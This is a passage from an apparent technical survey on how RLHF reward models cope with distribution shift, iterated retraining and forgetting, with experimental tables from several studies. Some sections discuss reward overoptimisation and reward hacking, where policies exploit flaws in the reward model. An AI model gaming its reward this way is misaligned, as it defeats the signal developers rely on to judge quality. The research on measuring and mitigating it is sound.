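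3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary preference loss at $\theta'$, and use it to update the original weights: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')$.

To first order, the loss at the temporary weights is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta')\approx\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\cdot\nabla J(\theta).$$

Training therefore favours weights at which spreading out the new scores also helps the model fit the old labels. This link is essential because $J$ is the same whichever answer scores higher, so widening the gap in a wrong ranking could raise it just as well.

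Dou and colleagues alternated between updating a 7-billion-parameter reward model and training the policy. Human raters compared the policy's answers to 100 prompts with its answers from before reinforcement learning.

| Round | Harmlessness wins | Helpfulness wins | Summarisation wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
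| 5 | – | – | 69% |

The best round also beat ordinary reinforcement learning, for example winning 67% of helpfulness comparisons and losing 5%, with the rest ties. But the comparison doesn't show how much ordinary training would have gained from the same number of rounds. The reward model's accuracy on the original validation pairs stayed about the same, while its score differences on new answers grew. Without a measurement of accuracy on labelled pairs of new answers, the win rates are only indirect evidence that the larger differences favour the better answers.

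DIAL, Wu and Choudhury's method, uses unlabelled data to make the new domain look like the old one inside the network. It adds a second output layer, the critic $f$, which learns to give high values to vectors $h$ from the labelled source domain and low values to vectors from the unlabelled target domain. With a limit on how steep $f$ can be, the largest achievable gap is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other:

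$$W=\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[f(h)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[f(h)].$$

Training then reduces both this distance and the ordinary preference loss on the source labels. Wu and Choudhury prove that if the reward's slope is at most $K$, the target error is at most the source error plus $KW/2$.

| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 62% | 66% | 66% |
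| Formal to messy posts (accuracy) | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset (accuracy) | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Argument fragments to essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In the translation test, DIAL did as well without target-language labels as a model trained with them. It closed little of the gap for essays.

Matching the two sets of vectors can pair good answers in one set with bad answers in the other. Wu and Choudhury describe an odd-one-out task in which each source example has one vegetable among fruits and each target example has one fruit among vegetables. The network could learn to choose whatever isn't a fruit and still make the two sets of vectors match overall, even though this rule is right for every source example and wrong for every target example.

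DIAL was also used during reinforcement learning, with the policy's latest answers as the target domain after each pass. On prompts that the policy should either answer or refuse, its true reward rose faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model. One limitation is that if the vectors matched perfectly, the policy's new answers would have the same distribution of scores as the old ones, even if they were better or worse overall.

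### Adapting to a new rater from examples

None of these methods can detect that the new raters want something different. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* gives a model a few of a new rater's choices as input and has it predict the next one, without changing its weights. This requires some new labels, 4 to 16 in the tests on real people.

In its theoretical version, a rater's reward is $w\cdot\phi$, as in the earlier linear example. Each example choice has a label $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and a vector $d$, which is the difference in features between the two options. The model averages $z\,d$ over the example choices and applies a fixed linear map to estimate $w$. However, average labels level off as preferences get stronger. If $w\cdot d$ doubles from 2 to 4, the average label rises only from 0.76 to 0.96. A linear map that suits one group of raters will therefore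 give inaccurate estimates of $w$ for others.

Decision times help because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of human choice, with suitable units of time $t$,

$$w\cdot d=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

The average time is 0.19 when $w\cdot d=2$ and 0.12 when it is 4, so the ratio recovers both values exactly. Replacing $z$ with $z/t$ makes the problem linear, so one map works for every rater.

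The paper concludes that adapting to unseen raters from binary choices alone is impossible, but its proof applies only to this simple network. Given enough varied choices, ordinary logistic regression could recover $w$ from how often the rater chooses each option. Still, a small GPT-2 model, which isn't limited to a linear map, had the same problem in simulation. Its accuracy was 92.5% for familiar types of rater and 69.4% for a new type. Adding decision times changed these figures to 90.5% and 87.5%.

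Using decision times raised accuracy for new participants from 63.1% to 70.5%, given 16 example choices, in a dataset of real choices between snacks by 42 people. The paper doesn't test chatbot answers, for which decision times would also depend on reading time.

### Generative reward models under shift

A generative reward model chooses between two responses by writing "A" or "B", so it can use the language model's existing output layer. Wang and colleagues compared this design with scalar reward models trained on the same 400,000 pairs, starting from the same Llama models.

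| Model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8B generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 8B GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| 3B scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3B generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| 3B GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

The generative models were less accurate on familiar data but more accurate on unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues suggest that judging two responses in one long text is harder and discourages overfitting. Avoiding a randomly initialised output layer and processing both responses at once may also help. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

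The generative model scores a single response $y$ by comparing it with a reference response in both orders and averaging the probabilities that $y$ wins. Averaging reduces any bias towards the response in the first or second position, but each score requires two evaluations.

GRAM is the researchers' improved version. It first learns to write both responses to each prompt, which needs no preference labels, and then learns to choose between them. The second stage treats each label as 90% certain, which changes the loss on a margin $m$ to

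$$-\log\sigma(m)+0.1\,m .$$

This loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2 and rises beyond it, so training doesn't push the model to become ever more confident. On its own, this change raised the 8-billion-parameter generative model's RewardBench score by only 0.7 points.

The unlabelled stage helps most when its text comes from the target domain. With 5,000 labelled summary pairs, accuracy was 56.5% without that stage, 67.4% with 100,000 unlabelled pairs that excluded summaries, and 74.7% when all the unlabelled pairs were summaries.

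The choice of base model also matters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write critiques before scoring was unsuccessful. The developers then switched to a 49-billion-parameter model already trained to reason. The short-story experiment also showed that a more accurate judge does not guarantee a better policy.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

When a reward model can't be made accurate everywhere, people can judge some cases instead. A small reward margin may indicate that the model is uncertain, but it may only mean that the answers are about equally good, in which case a person's choice adds little information. Disagreement among ensemble members is a better reason to request a human judgment, since it suggests that the existing labels don't determine which answer is better.

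Suppose a reward model ranks 750 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and the budget covers human checks of 200 pairs. If the checkers make no mistakes, checking 200 random pairs will correct about 50 errors. Checking the 200 pairs the model is least certain about will correct 100 if half of them are wrong. But if the model is confident in most of its errors and only 10% of the uncertain pairs are wrong, checking them will correct 20, fewer than random checking would.

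Confident errors are common when ensemble members share features. In the earlier example where length varied three times as much as quality, every member trained from zero weights would be 83% confident in the worse answer, so the members would not disagree at all. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where reinforcement learning can take the policy.

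Reinforcement learning also produces too many answers for people to check each doubtful one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the usual substitute as subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's variance from the reward, and explores a way to estimate uncertainty with only one model and less compute. With either estimate, the penalty discourages answers with uncertain scores, but the policy can still exploit wrong scores that have low estimated uncertainty.

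People therefore also need to check a random sample of confident cases from the highest-scoring answers. If they find no errors in 300, the bank can be 95% sure that the error rate among such answers is below 1%, until the policy changes again.

### Matching the method to the shift

The methods rest on different assumptions, so the right choice depends on what has changed.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | Most suitable for |
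|---|---|---|---|
| Text loss, HAF-RM | Nothing beyond the original pairs | Pretrained features are useful for judging the new data | Prompt and response shift |
| Ensembles, WARM | Several training runs | The models make different errors | Response and policy-induced shift |
| MetaRM | Unlabelled answers from the policy | The old labels still indicate which new answers are better | Policy-induced shift |
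| DIAL | Unlabelled data from the new domain | Good answers in one domain align with good answers in the other | Prompt and response shift |
| In-context adaptation | A few choices by the new rater | The features cover what the new rater cares about | Preference shift |
| Generative models | More computation per score | The language model can judge the new material | Prompt and response shift |
| Referral to people | Raters available during use | Errors come with visible doubt | Any shift that raises measured uncertainty |

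After a preference shift, better generalisation can even be harmful, because the reward model then applies the outdated standard more consistently to new questions.

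## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

None of these methods can show how people would judge the answers that the policy writes today. To find out, developers have to ask them. They can collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, but optimising against the new reward model changes the policy again, so the new labels soon go out of date too. The process becomes a cycle:

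1. Sample pairs of answers from the newest policy.
2. Ask people which answer in each pair is better.
3. Train a reward model on the new pairs, usually together with the old ones.
4. Optimise a policy against that reward model, then return to step 1.

Researchers call this retraining *iterated* or *online* RLHF. In the version that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises, each round trains the reward model on every preference pair collected so far. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely go through RLHF only once.

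### Early practice at Anthropic and Meta

The Atari agents described earlier already learned from labels on their latest play. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is an influential early account of a similar approach for chat assistants. Anthropic's reward models became less reliable at high scores, and the researchers suspected the training data contained too few very good answers. They had crowdworkers talk to the latest policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies roughly every week for about five weeks. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so they showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

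The final reward model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly when the original assistant had written the answers, 70% when an earlier reward model had selected them from several samples, and 67% when they came from the retrained policies. It had trained on all three kinds of answer, so the researchers took the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart.

They also tested whether fresh data helps when the amount of data stays the same. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the original assistant's answers, and another on an equally large dataset drawn evenly from the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. The test covered only helpfulness. The crowdworkers' work probably improved during the project, so the later labels may also have been better.

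*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar routine on a much larger scale. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model. The developers warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without examples from the latest policy, but the paper gives no measurement of the decline. They also kept public datasets of other models' answers in the reward model's training data. They saw no harm from these datasets and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit.

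The policy also needed old data. Meta trained the third version of the chat model only on answers sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which reportedly solved the problem, but the paper gives no figures for this either.

### Four rounds in a simulation

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested what developers should carry over from one round to the next. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels.

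In each round, the newest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a new reward model on these pairs for five passes, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every set-up, and scored the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions.

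They compared three ways to assemble the reward model's training data. In these runs, the policy restarted each time from the original fine-tuned model.

| Data for the fourth reward model | Pairs | True reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Lowest of the three, but far better than after one round |
| Sample from all four rounds | 1,000 | Slightly higher |
| All four rounds joined | 4,000 | Highest, especially between 50 and 200 nats of KL |

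After one round, the gold scores of policies that moved more than about 200 nats from their starting point collapsed below zero, but after four rounds the scores stayed positive with all three datasets.

The joined dataset was four times as large as the others, so its advantage could come from having more pairs or from including old ones. The fixed-size sample included old pairs without increasing the total and did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the advantage probably came from having more pairs. The small scale may exaggerate this effect. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and a single round here had 1,000. A company that collects 100,000 new pairs each month might gain much less from adding last month's.

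Old pairs can still contain information that new ones lack. Suppose the bank's staff mark down the chatbot's double apologies, so the next reward model penalises these apologies and the chatbot stops making them. The pairs from the following round then contain no double apologies. A reward model trained only on that round may not learn to penalise them, so the habit can return.

In the simulation, every reward model started from the same base model with a new output layer. If a new reward model lacked an old preference, it was therefore because its training data left out the pairs that expressed that preference, not because later training had overwritten it.

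### Reusing old reward models and policies

A developer could keep the old reward models instead of the old data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging all the models' scores, taking the minimum score, and averaging the models' weights. With the smaller reward models, none of these methods did clearly better than using the newest model alone.

One likely reason is that including an old model reintroduces its errors. If the first model scored answers that apologize twice very highly, their mean score can still exceed a plain answer's after the newest model has stopped making that error. Taking the minimum score avoids this problem, but then a low score from one outdated model can rule out a good new kind of answer.

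Combining reward models worked better when the models were larger. By the fourth round, using the mean or minimum of their scores came close to the result from training on the joined data. But running several models during policy training takes more compute, so keeping the data may still be simpler.

Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model was also safer than continuing from the previous round's policy. Policies that continued failed to undo the damage from earlier overoptimisation, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the old and new weights gave steady improvement but didn't catch up with a full restart within four rounds.

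### Whether the cycle settles

With joined data and a full restart, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed in each round. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, since an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. They rescaled both sets to mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy eventually rose in every round as the policy moved further away, most sharply in the first round.

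This measure can miss serious errors, because it does not depend on whether the same answers get the same scores. If the gold scores are symmetric around their mean, a reward model that reverses every ranking has a discrepancy of zero. Reward models trained on the latest round alone had a consistently low discrepancy in the fourth round, yet they produced worse policies than models trained on joined data did.

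Another experiment suggests that some overoptimisation persists because new policies find new exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on examples of exploits a policy had found, which left the model's test-set accuracy about the same. When a new policy was trained against the retrained model, its reward kept rising, but its performance on an independent measure still improved and then got worse. Most of the exploits this policy found were new. The experiment included only one round of retraining, so it doesn't contradict the gradual improvement in the simulation.

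In theory, the cycle has settled when retraining returns the same reward model. If $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ is the distribution of answers from a policy optimised against a reward model with weights $\phi$, a stable reward model $\phi^{*}$ satisfies

$$\phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi^{*})}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a point, but it needs a well-behaved loss and a policy that changes only a little when the reward model changes a little. As Wolf and colleagues note, reinforcement learning generally breaks the second condition. Take the earlier example of an answer with a starting probability of one in a million and a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$. When its lead in score rises from 1.0 to 1.8, its probability under the best policy jumps from about 2% to more than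 98%.

### Fifteen versions of a production chatbot

Meta used the cycle for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of the underlying model, built from Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and April 2025. After each release, Meta sampled conversations with the new version, had annotators compare possible replies, and trained new reward models on the accumulated comparisons. The annotators aimed to pick the more engaging reply, so these reward models measure how engaging a reply is, which is narrower than general quality.

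For *static* pairs, annotators read a finished conversation and judged two versions of the last reply. For *interactive* pairs, they chatted with the character and judged the replies at each turn. Each cell gives the percentage preference accuracy on static pairs, then on interactive pairs.

| Reward model trained on all data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
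|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The reward models averaged 57% accuracy on static pairs and 52% on interactive pairs from batches collected after their training data. Accuracy on a batch averaged 73% and 64%, respectively, once that batch was in the training data. Accuracy on earlier batches stayed level or rose slightly as new data came in. Nie and colleagues credit this to changing their annotation guidelines as little as possible, so that old and new labels did not conflict.

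The accuracy losses on later batches are as large as the worst drops between unrelated public datasets, which is surprising for one product with one set of guidelines. They also don't grow with time. The September model did as badly on October's static pairs, 25 days later, as on December's. If the policy and its users were drifting gradually, accuracy should have fallen gradually.

Part of the gap may come from differences between batches, such as which models wrote the replies. Scores would also rise if training and test pairs from the same batch share conversations or characters, because the reward model would be familiar with them. Training produced much smaller gains in a separate experiment in which three annotators judged each pair. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to at most 60.2% on labels from one randomly chosen annotator, and from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed. These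 figures come from a different sample, but they are a reason not to attribute the whole 16-point difference on static pairs to the reward model being out of date.

In the team's week-long randomised tests with users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12, for which the number of people engaging was almost unchanged and how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. The reward model preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing.

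So regular retraining did not prevent overoptimisation within a round. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning. The 65% limit is based mainly on one failure, but comparing two measurements is a sensible check. Anthropic's researchers used a similar check in 2022, when they trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, optimised a policy against one and looked for the point where the two models' scores diverged.

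Retraining the reward model can't fix every unwanted behaviour in the policy. In one test, the researchers deleted all emojis from replies before scoring them, so the reward model could not favour emojis. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, which would have to be fixed by changing the training prompts.

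### The cost of keeping up

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated retraining as effective but expensive and slow. Storage is a minor part of the expense. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 averaged about 800 tokens each, or roughly 5 gigabytes of plain text in total.

Computation grows faster. If every round adds $m$ pairs and each reward model starts afresh on all of them, $K$ rounds process

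$$m\,\frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

pairs per pass, compared with $mK$ when each model trains only on the latest batch. Joining the data costs 2.5 times as much over four rounds and eight times as much over 15. Reward model training is usually a single pass, so this may still be cheap next to the labels.

A reward model repeats its mistakes when it labels the policy's new answers itself, though this would save developers the most labeling effort. One baseline in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model to prefer the answer it scored highest for each prompt over the one it scored lowest. If the top answer scored well by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, this update raises its score further. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that updating a reward model's output layer on labels the model generated itself brought only a limited improvement. Adding information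 from the policy's internal state helped more.

A better way to save is to choose carefully which answers people label. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a larger reward model in place of human raters. They compared four schedules:

- *Offline*: collect all the labels on the original policy's answers, then train once.
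- *Periodic*: after every 25,600 labels, retrain the reward model and policy from their starting points on all the data so far.
- *Online*: adjust both models slightly after every 64 labels.
- *Online with selected pairs*: sample 16 answers to each prompt and request a label for the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagree most.

All three schedules with fresh answers beat the offline one. The last needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. That tenfold saving comes from both using fresh answers and selecting pairs. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that is far beyond the range of their data. The same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so the results have the same limitations as other gold-model experiments.

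They note that periodic retraining works better at shorter intervals but then requires more computation. A developer can decide when to retrain by labelling a small sample of comparisons. If a reward model normally picks the preferred response 73% of the time and has fallen to 57%, as on Meta's static pairs, 100 fresh comparisons will usually reveal the drop, which is more than three times the standard error. At 57%, the model has lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, and optimising hard against it would waste far more than the labels cost.

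### Do the simulation and the production case agree?

The results from practice and the simulation agree on the main points. Reward models improved when they trained on recent answers, keeping old data alongside the new did no visible harm, and overoptimisation could still occur after several rounds. Meta also started training each version from Llama 3.1, which is similar to the restarts that worked best in the simulation.

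Most of the improvement in the simulation came within three rounds, while Meta's fourteenth version still increased the number of people engaging by 8.8%. The simulation had a fixed source of instructions and a fixed standard of quality, so there was less and less left to learn, whereas Meta's users kept bringing new conversations. Meta's developers also changed more than the reward model. Image generation alone added 1.7% in version 9, for example, and a different reinforcement learning algorithm added 1.5% in another test. We therefore can't tell from the engagement figures how much of the later progress came from retraining.

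Every reward model in Meta's production comparison was trained on all the earlier batches, so the stable scores show that old and new labels are compatible, but not how much the old data helps. Only the simulation tested training without the old pairs, and there too each reward model started from the same base. Neither case tested continuing to train the existing reward model on the newest batch alone, which would take less compute.

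## How fine-tuning on a new domain erases earlier preferences

Continuing to train a reward model on only the newest comparisons takes the least compute of any way to update it. It is also the most likely to cause forgetting, because the new comparisons do not train the model to preserve its earlier scores.

### Two tasks and two weights

The linear reward from earlier, $r=w\cdot\phi$, has two features, quality and length. In task A, the bank's card questions, the better answer in every pair scores 1 higher on both features, so $d_A=(1,1)$. Training the weights from zero until the margin reaches 2 gives $w=(1,1)$. In task B, the mortgage questions, both answers in each pair are equally good and the staff prefer the one shorter by 1, so $d_B=(0,-1)$. The model has learned to reward length, so it starts task B with a margin of −1. Each training step then adds a multiple of $(0,-1)$ to the weights.

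| Stage | Weights (quality, length) | Margin on A | Probability on A | Margin on B | Probability on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task A | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | −1 | 0.27 |
| During task B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.50 |
| During task B | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 |
| After task B | (1, −2) | −1 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.88 |
| A solution to both | (4, −2) | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |

The model ends up ranking every mortgage pair correctly and every card pair incorrectly. The two tasks don't conflict, though, since the weights $(4,-2)$ satisfy both. These weights correspond to staff who care a great deal about quality and mildly dislike length. The staff seemed to like long answers on card questions only because the longer answers were also better.

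Training on task B correctly made the length weight negative, but the quality weight should have risen from 1 to 4 to compensate. Mortgage pairs never differ in quality, so training on them can't change that weight. Training on both sets of pairs together reaches $(4,-2)$, because the card pairs keep pushing both weights up while the mortgage pairs push the length weight down.

More generally, a step of size $\eta$ on a pair from B changes the margin of a pair from A by

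$$\Delta m_A=\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m_B)\big)\;d_A\cdot d_B .$$

If $d_A\cdot d_B$ is negative, as here, training on B damages A. If it is positive, training on B helps A, and if it is zero, A doesn't change.

Preference accuracy is a late sign of this damage. The margin on A falls from the first step, but the model still ranks every card pair correctly until the margin reaches zero. Real pairs have a range of margins, so accuracy falls gradually, starting with the pairs with the smallest margins. A developer can see the problem sooner by tracking margins on old pairs.

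### Drifting features and real disagreements

In a neural network the features change too. An explicit reward model computes $\langle u,h\rangle$, and training on new pairs alters both the output weights $u$ and the vector $h$ of every answer, including old ones. The score of an old answer changes by

$$\langle \Delta u,\,h\rangle+\langle u+\Delta u,\,\Delta h\rangle .$$

The second term can be large even if $u$ stays fixed. Suppose one direction in $h$ represents clear step-by-step instructions, and the scores for card answers depend on it. If mortgage training makes that direction represent quoted contract terms instead, the output layer will still give it the same weight, and card answers will gain or lose points based on whether they quote contract terms. The ANCHOR experiments in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* fit this account, but they measured accuracy on datasets the model had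 never trained on, so they are evidence of drift rather than forgetting.

Some losses come from conflicting preferences rather than drift. If card staff prefer the friendlier of two answers to a question and mortgage staff prefer the other, no scoring rule fits both. When a share $p$ of the labels comes from card staff, the best margin in favor of the friendlier answer is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero for an even split. Training on one group after the other leaves the model with the later group's preference. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trains a language model by reinforcement learning in one domain after another, predicts forgetting mainly when a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one on similar prompts, such as rewarding concise answers after rewarding detailed reasoning.

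A developer can tell forgetting from conflict by training a fresh model on both datasets at once. If that model ranks pairs from both datasets well, the model trained on them in sequence has forgotten preferences it could have kept. If the fresh model also does badly, the two datasets' standards conflict or the model is too small to hold both. Size can matter. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) found that on RewardBench, 150-million-parameter reward models, each specialised in one domain, beat a 400-million-parameter model trained on all the domains at once.

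Overfitting is another common reason reward models get worse with more training. They memorise their training pairs easily, and a second pass over the same data can make their performance collapse, even without a new domain. An overfitted model does worse on fresh pairs from the current source, whereas a model that is forgetting does better on fresh pairs from the new source and worse on the old ones. Stopping after one pass limits overfitting, but one pass over entirely new pairs can still cause forgetting. Small datasets can cause both at once. In *FLoRA* (2025), for example, a robot's reward model learned a new style of closing a drawer from a few comparisons and then gave high rewards in only a narrow range of situations.

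### A general reward model on four new domains

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of forgetting in explicit reward models. They trained LLaMA-7B for one pass on about 91,000 helpfulness and harmlessness pairs from Anthropic. They then trained separate copies for one more pass, each on a single new domain: academia, business, entertainment, or literature and art.

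Cheng and colleagues simulated the new preferences by having ChatGPT answer 13,000 instructions in the voices of a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. Each voice had its own domain, such as business for the manager, where its answer counted as better than the others. The instructions came from Alpaca, a public dataset whose original answers, written by GPT-3, counted as the best in a fifth domain called Normal.

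The table shows preference accuracy in per cent. WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM are two further preference datasets that this reward model had not trained on.

| Further training | Helpful | Harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 72.5 | 64.0 | 90.8 | – |
| Business | 70.3 | 73.4 | 61.0 | 86.8 | 78.2 |
| Entertainment | 71.7 | 70.8 | 55.3 | 77.8 | 88.3 |
| Literature and art | 72.7 | 72.8 | 62.4 | 89.1 | 84.9 |
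| Academia | 70.7 | 73.5 | 64.0 | 87.8 | 80.9 |
| Normal | 68.2 | 73.3 | 39.0 | 33.1 | 92.1 |

Fine-tuning on the four professional domains did little harm to the preferences the model had trained on in the general stage. Helpfulness accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.7 points, and the change in harmlessness accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.0. A model trained on business pairs without the general stage scored only 53.2% on helpfulness.

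Fine-tuning on the Normal domain did far more damage, cutting accuracy on GPT-4-LLM from 90.8% to 33.1%. The model had reversed its old preferences, as in the two-weight example, since losing them would have left accuracy at about 50%.

The reversal looks more like conflict than forgetting. GPT-4-LLM takes its instructions from the same Alpaca collection, but its labels come from GPT-4, which scored answers by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older open model. GPT-4 presumably gave higher scores to the stronger models' fuller answers, while the Normal pairs rank GPT-3's answers above ChatGPT's. The prompts are similar but the preferences are opposed, the combination *Nemotron-Cascade* warns about. A reward model trained on Normal pairs alone scored 26.1% on GPT-4-LLM, so the general stage had made hardly any difference by the end.

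Cheng and colleagues conclude that more varied general training protects old preferences. They trained another general model that also learned from WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM before it moved on to the new domains. Averaging their final results over the four professional domains gives these changes in accuracy, in points:

| Test set | General stage: helpful and harmless only | General stage: all four datasets |
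|---|---|---|
| Helpful | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| WebGPT | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4-LLM | −5.4 | −0.3 |

The protection is substantial for GPT-4-LLM, slight for helpfulness and harmlessness, and absent for WebGPT. On WebGPT, the varied model started higher, at 71.3% instead of 64.0%, but lost just as much.

The varied model also shows the clearest forgetting in the study. It had trained on WebGPT's pairs, but training on the Normal domain then cut its accuracy on them from 71.3% to 43.9%. On GPT-4-LLM, which it had also trained on, its accuracy was still 78.5%, compared with 33.1% for the other model.

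The paper also reports that adding a language-modelling loss, similar to the text loss described earlier, while the model learns the new domain helps protect earlier preferences. It calls the protection significant at a weight of 0.1. But in the final results for the model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness, the loss at this weight changed accuracy on those two sets by less than 0.4 points in every domain, and sometimes lowered it. It also lowered accuracy on GPT-4-LLM in four of the five domains. A weight of 1.0 had more effect. In the business domain, it kept helpfulness accuracy 1.6 points higher but lowered accuracy on the business preferences by 5.4 points, so some of the protection came from the model learning less about the new domain.

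The starting model mattered more than the extra loss. When the researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA already fine-tuned on GPT-3's answers, training on the four professional domains lowered helpfulness by an average of 3.3 points, twice the drop with LLaMA itself. They suspect that the earlier fine-tuning had overfitted the model. If so, a reward model built on a heavily fine-tuned chatbot may forget more of its earlier preferences when it is trained on a new domain.

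There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. The new preferences are mostly about voice, and learning to tell a poet's voice from a manager's may not change the network much. Cheng and colleagues also didn't train a model on the general and domain pairs together, so the experiment can't fully separate forgetting from conflict between the two sets of preferences.

### How little direct evidence there is

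Few studies of explicit language reward models train a finished model further and then rerun the old tests.

In a side experiment in *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 reward model on UltraFeedback, then continued training it on a small set of maths or coding pairs.

| RewardBench category | Before | After maths pairs | After coding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
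| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Chat, hard | 47.6 | 48.5 | 48.2 |
| Safety | 44.6 | 44.4 | 44.3 |
| Code | 78.9 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| Maths | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.9 |

No category's accuracy fell by more than 1.3 points. This is only mildly reassuring, because the model had hardly learned anything new. Its accuracy on the coding pairs rose from 76.2% to 89.3%, but it had just trained on those pairs, and its accuracy on RewardBench's coding questions didn't improve. The model was also below chance on safety and hard chat questions before the extra training, so its accuracy there had little room to fall.

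Together, these two experiments cover 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, simulated preferences and one very small dataset. Neither updates a reward model several times with new human labels, as a company would in practice. Developers of other kinds of reward model do treat forgetting as a risk. *HPSv3++* (2026), for example, extends an image reward model to pictures from newer generators and removes the part of each update that conflicts with what the model learned earlier.

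### Training on one objective after another

The most detailed measurements come from implicit reward models. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (*Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation on one objective and then on another. They did eight runs, using four datasets and both orders. They trained only a LoRA adapter of about 84 million parameters, roughly 1% of the model.

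After each training stage, the researchers computed the implicit reward relative to the original model and counted how often the preferred answer got the higher reward. The original model gives every answer a reward of zero, so it scores 50% when ties count as half. The table shows scores on the objective trained first. Its last column gives the score on that objective after training only on the other one, which indicates how compatible the two are.

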